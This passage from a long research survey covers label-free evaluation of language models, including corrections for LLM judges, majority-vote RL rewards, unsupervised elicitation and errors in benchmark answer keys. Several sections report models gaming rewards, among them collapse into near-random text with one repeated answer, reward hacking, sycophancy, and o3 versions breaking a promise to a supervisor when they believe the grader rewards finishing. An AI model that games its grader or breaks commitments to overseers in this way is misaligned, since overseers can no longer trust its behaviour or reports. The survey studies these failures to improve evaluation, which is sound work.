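Evaluators can also choose which outputs to label. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) use a method without labels to score how risky each verdict from a panel of judges is, so that people can review the riskiest. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the panel was wrong on 34% of items overall and on 20% of the half with the lowest risk scores. Many errors therefore remain among verdicts that look safe, as with the consistency filter on financial questions. The reviewed items also aren't a random sample, so evaluators can't put them straight into the formulas above.

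### When the labelled sample differs from later use

Suppose an evaluator labels outputs from an old model that is right 50% of the time, then uses the labels to correct a judge's scores for a new model that is right 77% of the time. The judge passes 95% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones from both models. It therefore passes 62.5% of the old outputs, 12.5 points too many, and 80% of the new ones. Prediction-powered inference subtracts 12.5 from 80 and gets 67.5%, over 9 points too low. PPI++ does worse, at about 62%, because it relies more on the old model's pass rate. The error-rate correction gets the correct 77%.

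Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction because it can still work when the share of good outputs differs between the labelled and unlabelled sets. It requires only that the judge's error rates on good outputs and on bad outputs be the same in both sets. Prediction-powered inference requires the average difference between judge and human scores to be the same in both sets, and that difference usually changes with the share of good outputs.

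*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that this assumption can also fail, even when the prompts are identical, because a new model may write in a style the judge favours. It proposes checking each model's corrected scores against some human labels. If the average difference isn't zero, the evaluator should recalibrate or not report a pass rate.

Fiedler tested what happens when an evaluator uses one labelled set to correct the scores of two models. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points.

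| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Error-rate correction, one labelled set for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Error-rate correction, separate labels for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the correction with shared labels put the wrong model ahead by 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge accepted Gemma 3's right answers only 9 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 38 points for Qwen 2.5. The correction divides by this difference, so with a 9-point difference, a one-point error in the judge's pass rate becomes an error of about 11 points in the estimate. With separate labels, the correction no longer confidently favoured the wrong model, but the interval ran from −64 to +53. PPI++ put the right model ahead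 but made its lead about three times too large.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, and how much they differ between models, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a reason not to share labels between models, but sharing can mislead even when the difference is small. In mathematics, the difference was not statistically significant, yet the correction with shared labels still showed a significant lead for Qwen 2.5 that did not exist. Checking the error rates also requires labels for each model, which removes much of the benefit of sharing them.

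### When raters legitimately disagree

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks where more than one rating can be right, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic when the answer depends on cultural context.

Suppose 40 of 100 raters think "not toxic" is the only reasonable answer, while the other 60 think either answer is reasonable. If the form allows only one answer and the 60 all choose "not toxic", the label looks unanimous. If the form allows raters to select every reasonable answer, 60% of them will include "toxic". An evaluator who wants to catch anything most people could reasonably call toxic needs the result from the second form.

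When human raters are forced to choose one answer to an ambiguous item, a judge may choose the opposite one. Prediction-powered inference would then treat the difference as judge error and correct the score towards the human answers. More labels would make the corrected score more precise but would not fix this problem.

Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge that standard validation selected performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for ambiguity. One remedy is to let raters select every answer they find reasonable. Another is to tell them to answer "maybe" when both answers are reasonable. The evaluator must still decide how many raters have to find "toxic" reasonable before a comment counts as toxic, which is a policy choice that statistics can't settle.

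Labels can also be biased towards the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. If this influenced the raters, the judge would look more accurate than it is, and any correction based on their labels would be too small.

### Testing a judge with no reference answers

If there are no trustworthy labels, de Wynter's procedure tests whether a judge knows how to apply a rubric. In each round, the judge produces a similar item and faces one of the two checks described earlier, chosen at random. The share of items on which the judge passes every round indicates how far to trust it.

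The procedure can also reverse the judge's label when the judge fails a check, with a probability that the evaluator chooses. De Wynter's theorem gives an upper limit on the resulting expected accuracy. For a judge that is 80% accurate, the limit is 88% after three rounds with a 40% chance of reversal. The theorem assumes that the two labels are equally common and that the judge lacks the knowledge to pass the checks on exactly the items it mislabels, so it doesn't cover a judge that guesses a label correctly but can't pass the checks.

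The stated chance of missing an untrustworthy judge after three rounds, 1 in 64, may be too low. A judge that could always prepare for one of the two checks would have a 1 in 2 chance of passing each round, and so a 1 in 8 chance of passing all three. More rounds would reduce this risk.

The verifier must also be able to determine whether an item meets each criterion. This is easy for the strings of zeros and ones in de Wynter's first experiment, but much harder for a criterion such as "the reply is polite", where the verifier may need its own judge. The procedure doesn't measure how often a judge accepts good and bad outputs, so it can't replace the labelled sample in an error-rate correction.

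## What happens when a model is trained on these signals?

Evaluators usually apply these measures to finished models. Developers can also use them as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that score well. This requires no labels, but after training, a high score may no longer indicate that an output is correct.

A measure that tracks correctness does so on the outputs of existing models. Training on that measure pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, which may be something existing models rarely do. For example, few models give the same answer to every question, but training that rewards agreement can produce one that does.

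### Reinforcing a wrong majority

In the simplest version, a developer samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as the label and rewards every answer that matches it. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer A 50% of the time, the right answer B 30% and another wrong answer C 20%. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive how far one round of training can raise the majority answer's share, p:

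new p = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Here β controls how close the model must stay to its previous version. If β is 1.44, e^(1/β) is about 2, so each full round doubles the odds of A.

| Rounds | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (wrong) | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |
| 1 | 67% | 20% | 13% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 66% |
| 4 | 94% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 89% |

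The model becomes far more consistent while its accuracy falls from 30% to under 4%. Each round of real training makes only part of this change, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share still approaches 100% as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote. If the correct answer, B, had been the majority answer, the same training would have made the model right nearly every time.

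Encouraging varied answers does not solve this. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that any method of doing so that treats all answers alike leaves the order of their probabilities unchanged, so the model may still sample B, but B can't become more likely than A.

### Gains from majority-vote rewards

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers. For each question, they used the majority vote among 64 sampled answers as the label. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five models before and after training.

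| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains were much larger in mathematics than on GPQA's science questions. After training, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate than the original model's majority vote, so the model had learned more than how to reproduce that vote.

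On AIME, only 37% of the 7B model's majority votes were right at first. Zuo and colleagues explain that the method could still work because a wrong answer that differs from the majority answer correctly gets no reward, even when the majority answer is wrong too. The model's wrong answers were widely scattered, so 92% of the rewards were correct. But most rewards can be correct even when training reinforces only wrong answers. For example, if the most common answer to a question is wrong and makes up 16% of the answers, while 10% are right and 74% are wrong in other ways, then 74% of the rewards are correct but every reinforced answer is wrong.

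Some of the improvement may also come from how the models presented their answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 36.3% on the middle one, so its low scores were probably not mainly due to difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072, so some may have been cut off before they were finished. After training, its answers to these problems averaged 624 tokens, and it scored 71.2% on them.

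### When the training collapses

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) compared majority-vote rewards with rewards from an answer key, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The two kinds of reward worked about equally well on two of three training sets. On the third, DAPO, a set of about 17,400 mathematics problems, the model trained with majority-vote rewards improved on separate tests for 400 to 600 steps. Its accuracy then collapsed while the reward jumped, because it had learned to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. A similar collapse occurred on one of the other sets after longer training.

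He et al. found this rise and fall with five label-free rewards on Qwen3-1.7B. Rewarding high-probability answers made the model's answers very short, and two rewards for low uncertainty led to repetitive text. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

Training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, but training on 512 or more collapsed. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model too little to do general damage, which would make majority-vote rewards safer for adapting a model to one test than for large-scale training. In one run, almost all the majority answers to the 32 training problems were wrong, yet scores on other tests still rose, so the gain can't have come from learning the right answers to those problems. When they trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using a related reward for confidence, its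 answer switched between right and wrong on only three.

A developer without labels may not notice a collapse, because the reward keeps rising. In the DAPO run, the model's outputs also moved sharply away from those of the original model, which could serve as a warning. He et al. propose measuring how soon a model collapses as a way to choose models for further training that takes little compute. They say this needs no labels, but they define the collapse by comparing the rewards with those an answer key would give.

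### Searching for coherent labels

The idea of finding correct answers through coherence is older than these experiments. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. For each yes-or-no question, the researchers write one statement that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". The probe gives these statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the sum of two terms:

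consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. CCS sorts statements into two groups but does not identify which group is true, so Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever choice was more accurate.

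Features other than truth can also satisfy both terms. Suppose each prompt mentions what a character, Alice, thinks. Exactly one of the two statements matches Alice's opinion, so a probe that gives that statement a probability of 1 and the other 0 has zero loss, even if Alice is always wrong. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) found CCS making this kind of mistake.

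Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a requirement that the labels help predict one another. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

The method measures mutual predictability by using a pretrained model to estimate the probability of each label given all the other labelled examples, then summing the log probabilities. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

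Suppose there are two pairs of opposing claims to label. In the first pair, one claim is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the other is the reverse. The second pair compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. The two claims in each pair must have opposite labels, which leaves 4 of the 16 possible sets of labels. The set that favours both honesty and correct code scores highest if it best fits the model's concept of harmlessness.

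Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels that ICM found. The table shows their accuracy.

| Task | ICM labels | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Is this answer to a TruthfulQA question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) |
| Which reply in the Alpaca dataset is better? | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human label per item) |
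| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) |

People got about 60% of the blog posts right, so ICM drew out an ability that training on their labels would not have. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant without human labels. On average it matched an assistant trained on human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic model gave those scores, so they depend on its standard.

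ICM works only for concepts that are already prominent in the model. In one test, the "better" of two poems was whichever mentioned the sun, and ICM was no more accurate than guessing. Without the penalty for contradictions, ICM almost always gave every Alpaca pair the same label.

The most prominent concept can also be the wrong one. Canavan and colleagues tested CCS and similar methods, including one related to ICM that needs less compute. When the prompt described a character agreeing with one of the solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Their confidence was about as high on political opinions as on mathematics. Each method still produced a full set of labels, so these failures could go unnoticed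 without an answer key.

### Ignoring irrelevant cues

Developers can also train a model to respond the same way with or without an irrelevant cue in the prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies this to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. The model first answers a question. The researchers then add a line saying the user prefers a wrong option, and train the model to give its original answer. A second method trains the model to have similar activations for both prompts.

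The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally in four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without lowering accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions. Training on the answers worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into fulfilling harmful requests. Both methods train the model to match its own response to the plain question, so they can't correct a mistake that it makes without the cue.

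In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training, including these two, on 108 models they had trained to misbehave. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, but increased sycophancy. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

Their explanation is that consistency training suppresses bad behaviour that varies between prompts and strengthens bad behaviour that is stable. Their sycophantic models had already learned to confirm users' answers, while Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, which may explain the different results. Much of the reduction in reward hacking also appeared when models were trained on their own outputs without any selection for consistency, so consistency was probably not the main reason for it.

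### Siding with the grader

A model can also learn to do whatever it believes its grader rewards, even when its developer wants something else. This is hard to detect because graders usually reward what developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what the model believed about each. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy was trained on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were reversed.

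Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that would help it finish a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, so the model's good behaviour seems to have depended on what it thought would score well.

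Højmark and colleagues also used documents about trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, while their choices between users and OpenAI's leadership changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The method gave similar results for a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to cheat on tests. On one coding preference, this version shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

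The o3 results come from a single training run, and the study did not compare different kinds of reward, so it doesn't show whether label-free rewards make this problem worse than rewards based on an answer key would.

### Which rewards need held-out checks?

Checks on held-out data are most clearly needed when a model is trained on majority votes or model judges' verdicts, because experiments with both have shown accuracy falling while the reward rises. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on an evaluator's verdicts eventually learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator accepted. Adding true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented this.

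Labels can also be kept out of training and used only to decide when to stop, as Shafayat and colleagues recommend. Collecting more votes does not replace labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a bias in the majority answer is generally impossible to identify without outside information. Running code or checking a proof can sometimes provide that information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools in this way to correct popular but wrong answers.

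The other signals need different checks. Models can overfit to familiar constraints, so a test of instruction adherence should include constraint types that were absent from training. ArbitrageForecaster made forecasts obey one logical rule but break another more badly, so a developer who rewards coherence should check forecasts against other rules and, where possible, real outcomes. Africa and Mani advise developers who train a model to ignore cues to look for bad habits that the training may have strengthened.

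The results for o3 suggest that testing a model on new questions may not be enough. If the model behaves well because it detects what the grader rewards, it may pass any test with a similar grader. At least some tests should therefore look like ordinary use and have a different grader from the one used in training.

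## Are benchmarks with answer keys more valid?

Collecting some labels remedies several of the problems with label-free measures. An answer key measures correctness directly, but the key can be wrong. Even with a perfect key, the questions may not represent the ability the test is named after.

### How often the key is wrong

The best-known check is *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), for which 14 experts re-examined 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The paper estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Virology was the worst subject: 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and 33 of those had the wrong answer in the key. Some errors in other subjects came from copying. In college chemistry, for example, part of a long question was sometimes copied as option A, and option D was lost.

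They also report that the errors change rankings. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to first in virology when they counted only sound questions. These ranks overstate the change, because the first ranking covered many more models than the second, which had ten. The second ranking also used only 43 questions. Four models tied for first, and the best and worst of the ten were three questions apart.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples of 15 older benchmarks to produce "platinum" versions, on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question on which at least one model disagreed with the key. This saves much work but misses faulty questions on which every model agrees with the key. They report that 5% of GSM8K questions are faulty, although they removed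 26 of the 300 in their sample, or about 9%. Faulty questions caused 48% of the models' apparent errors on GSM8K and 77% on SVAMP, an easier set of arithmetic problems.

Harder tests tend to have worse answer keys, probably because fewer people can check them. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam without changes. They revised 1,143, though not always the answer, and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version overall, and 30 to 40 points higher where the original question or answer was wrong. Together, these gains suggest that about a quarter of the questions had such an error. Nie and colleagues used questions from this exam to choose their screen for unsolved problems, so some of the answers they wanted it to reject as wrong may have been right.

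FrontierMath's main collection, which has known answers, had similar trouble. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Answer keys calculated by a program can be wrong too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that one tax program omitted a rule that an amount can't fall below zero. Restoring the rule changed 27 of 300 answers.

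Experts also make mistakes in their own specialities. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to have failed several, but when the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answers were right in all these cases. Its final score was 49 out of 50. Because the checks started from Astra's apparent mistakes, they could have missed errors in the key that Astra also made, but the answers are numbers that are hard to match by chance.

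### When the grader is wrong

Even with a correct key, a grader can mark a correct answer wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 308 apparent errors on six benchmarks. They attributed 194 to the question or its reference solution, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the key's answer, √6P/18.

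GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the corrections. But the physicists had examined only questions that the model failed on every attempt, and they dropped 86 of the 202 questions as faulty. Dropping 86 questions on which the model scored zero would by itself raise its score from 47.3% to about 82%. The corrected score may be fair for well-posed questions, but nobody looked for faulty questions on which the model had received credit.

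The results on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, are more convincing. Physicists reviewed all 50 questions regardless of how the model had answered, repaired 29 and dropped only one. With the same grader, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

### What a 5% error rate does near the top

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A model that answers everything correctly scores 95%. The table shows how less accurate models score if their mistakes never match the key's wrong answers.

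| True accuracy | Score | Share of answers marked wrong that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 100% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |
| 97% | 92.2% | 62% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |

The measured gap between the second and third models is 1.9 points, close to the true gap of 2. But the second model actually makes a third as many mistakes as the third model, while on the test it appears to make three-quarters as many. This difference matters to anyone deciding whether a model is reliable enough to work unsupervised.

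Errors in the key can also hide real failures. Vendrow and colleagues found that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus, got exactly 737, and rounded up to 738 buses. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. An evaluator who dismissed the last 5% of errors as noise would have missed this failure.

Rankings become unreliable when some models match the wrong keys. Suppose a model answers 960 of the 1,000 questions correctly, and 25 of its 40 mistakes match a wrong key. It gets credit for 935 correct answers and 25 incorrect ones, so it scores 96%, while a perfect model scores 95%. This could happen if the model learned the key from contaminated training data, or makes the same mistakes as whoever wrote the key. In the worst case, two models whose scores differ by ten points are equally accurate. A model that scores 100%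 by matching all 50 wrong keys is truly 95% accurate, and so is a model that scores 90% but answers those 50 questions correctly.

Errors in an answer key can have little effect on rankings. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer key of a medical test. Removing the 125 questions it flagged raised the scores of all 12 models by two to three points and changed the order of only two models, which had been tied. The auditor was a model, so some of its flags may be wrong.

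Even an answer key with 5% errors is hard for a label-free measure to beat. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on financial questions, treating consistent answers as right and inconsistent ones as wrong would have been wrong for 12% of the observations.

### Using agreement to find wrong keys

The two approaches can also help each other. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from three developers. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve, and the models were right in 61 of them. But the method caught only 34 of 85 wrong keys that earlier re-annotation had corrected.

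Some of the "shared errors" in studies of correlated mistakes are therefore probably right answers to questions with a wrong key. How many depends on the test and the models. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that three models that read images agreed with one another against the key on 8.9% of the questions in one benchmark. It treats these questions only as candidates for review, because when two of the models were both marked wrong, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time. That figure doesn't establish how often the models shared a real mistake, since it includes any questions on which both were right and the key was wrong.

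Questions that every model fails are also worth checking. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined a set of questions about pictures, with ten people answering each question. For 13% of all the questions, at most three of the ten people gave the official answer. Among the questions that every model failed, that figure was 53%. Checking only suspicious questions will mostly turn up corrections that raise the models' scores, so the check should include a random sample of the rest.

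### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened these down to 522. Then 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

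About 78% of the papers defined the ability they meant to test, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their questions from easily available data. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid.

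Bean and colleagues give AIME as an example of the risk in reusing human exams. Contestants can't use calculators, so the numbers in the problems are easy to work with. A model's score on AIME may therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.52. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

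The name TheoPhysEval suggests a broader ability than the benchmark measures. Astra's 98% is good evidence that it can carry out well-defined calculations in theoretical physics. But Chandra and colleagues point out that such calculations come late in research, after someone has built a theory and found the right question to ask, and that agents had not yet produced a notable breakthrough in the field. A label-free score has the same problem, and the evaluator must also show that it tracks correctness.

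### Good rankings, no help with answers

A label-free score can rank models perfectly and still be useless for finding wrong answers. Suppose three models each answer 1,000 questions, and an answer counts as consistent if it stays the same when the question is reworded.

| Model | Consistency | Accuracy | Consistent answers that are right | Inconsistent answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
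| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 420 of 700 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 560 of 800 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 720 of 900 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

Across the models, the correlation between consistency and accuracy is exactly 1, but within each model, a consistent answer is no more likely to be right than an inconsistent one. If a user of model A kept only its consistent answers, 40% of them would be wrong, the same share as among all its answers.

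General ability could produce this pattern by raising both. For instance, the near-perfect correlation that Wasif and colleagues found on eye charts does not show which individual answers were right.

Pooling the answers from all three models hides the problem. Of the 2,400 consistent answers, 1,700 are right (71%), compared with 400 of the 600 inconsistent ones (67%). Consistency seems to help predict whether an individual answer is right, but only because a larger share of the consistent answers comes from the better models.

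### Validating a label-free score

An evaluator who wants to use a label-free score can first test it where labels exist:

1. Choose labelled tasks that resemble the target in subject, format and difficulty, and check a random sample of the key.
2. Settle the prompts, the number of samples and any thresholds before looking at the labels.
3. Across models, measure how well the score tracks accuracy, and compare it with a simple baseline such as general ability.
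4. Within each model, measure how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, and report the error rate among the answers it would accept.

The first step matters because errors in the answer key make a good label-free score look worse than it is. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a label-free score separates its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. If the key is wrong on 10% of the questions, and the model never matches a wrong key, the measured AUROC is about 0.86 instead of 1.

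The baseline in the third step is a test of what psychologists call discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that measures of one ability should agree with one another, and that the pattern of correlations should also distinguish that ability from others. One way to check is to use a partial correlation, which removes the part that general ability can explain:

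r = (r_sa − r_sg × r_ag) / √((1 − r_sg²)(1 − r_ag²))

Here s is the label-free score, a is accuracy on the target task and g is general ability, perhaps measured by an unrelated exam. Suppose s and a have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.85 with g. The partial correlation between s and a, controlling for g, is (0.8 − 0.7225)/(1 − 0.7225), or about 0.28. Most of what the score seemed to show about accuracy could have been learned from the exam, much as with the consistency checks on forecasts.

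This comparison needs many models, preferably from different developers. With only 15 models, even a partial correlation of 0.5 would not be clearly different from zero. The fourth step needs many questions but can work with a single model, so an evaluator may be able to validate a score for one purpose but not the other.

### When the target is harder than any labelled task

Validation on easy questions can be misleading. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) measured how often answers were wrong when all eight candidates agreed. The error rate was 13% to 22% on three medical tests, but 79% on MedXpertQA, a much harder one. An evaluator who had validated unanimity on the first three tests would have greatly overestimated its reliability on MedXpertQA.

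Some of this rise is expected, because right answers are rarer on hard questions, but the signal may also get worse. Many mistakes on easy questions are slips that vary between attempts, while on hard questions a model may repeat the same mistake because it lacks a fact or makes a wrong assumption. Labelled tasks are also ones that somebody has already managed to answer, and models may have trained on similar questions with their solutions.

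*Unanimously Wrong* also tested whether models would change a unanimous answer when shown retrieved evidence against it. On the three easier tests, they changed 14% to 27% of their wrong answers and 3% to 6% of their right ones. This method helps a little, but it would probably help less on a question nobody has solved, because there may be no relevant evidence to retrieve.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by reporting results on the labelled questions separately for each level of difficulty. If the error rate among accepted answers rises steeply with difficulty, evaluators have no good reason to expect it to stop rising at the limit of human ability. They can also validate the score on tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as forecasts that have since resolved or proofs that a computer can verify. These tasks can have a reliable key even when no human could solve them,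 but they may not resemble the open-ended questions for which evaluators most need a label-free score.
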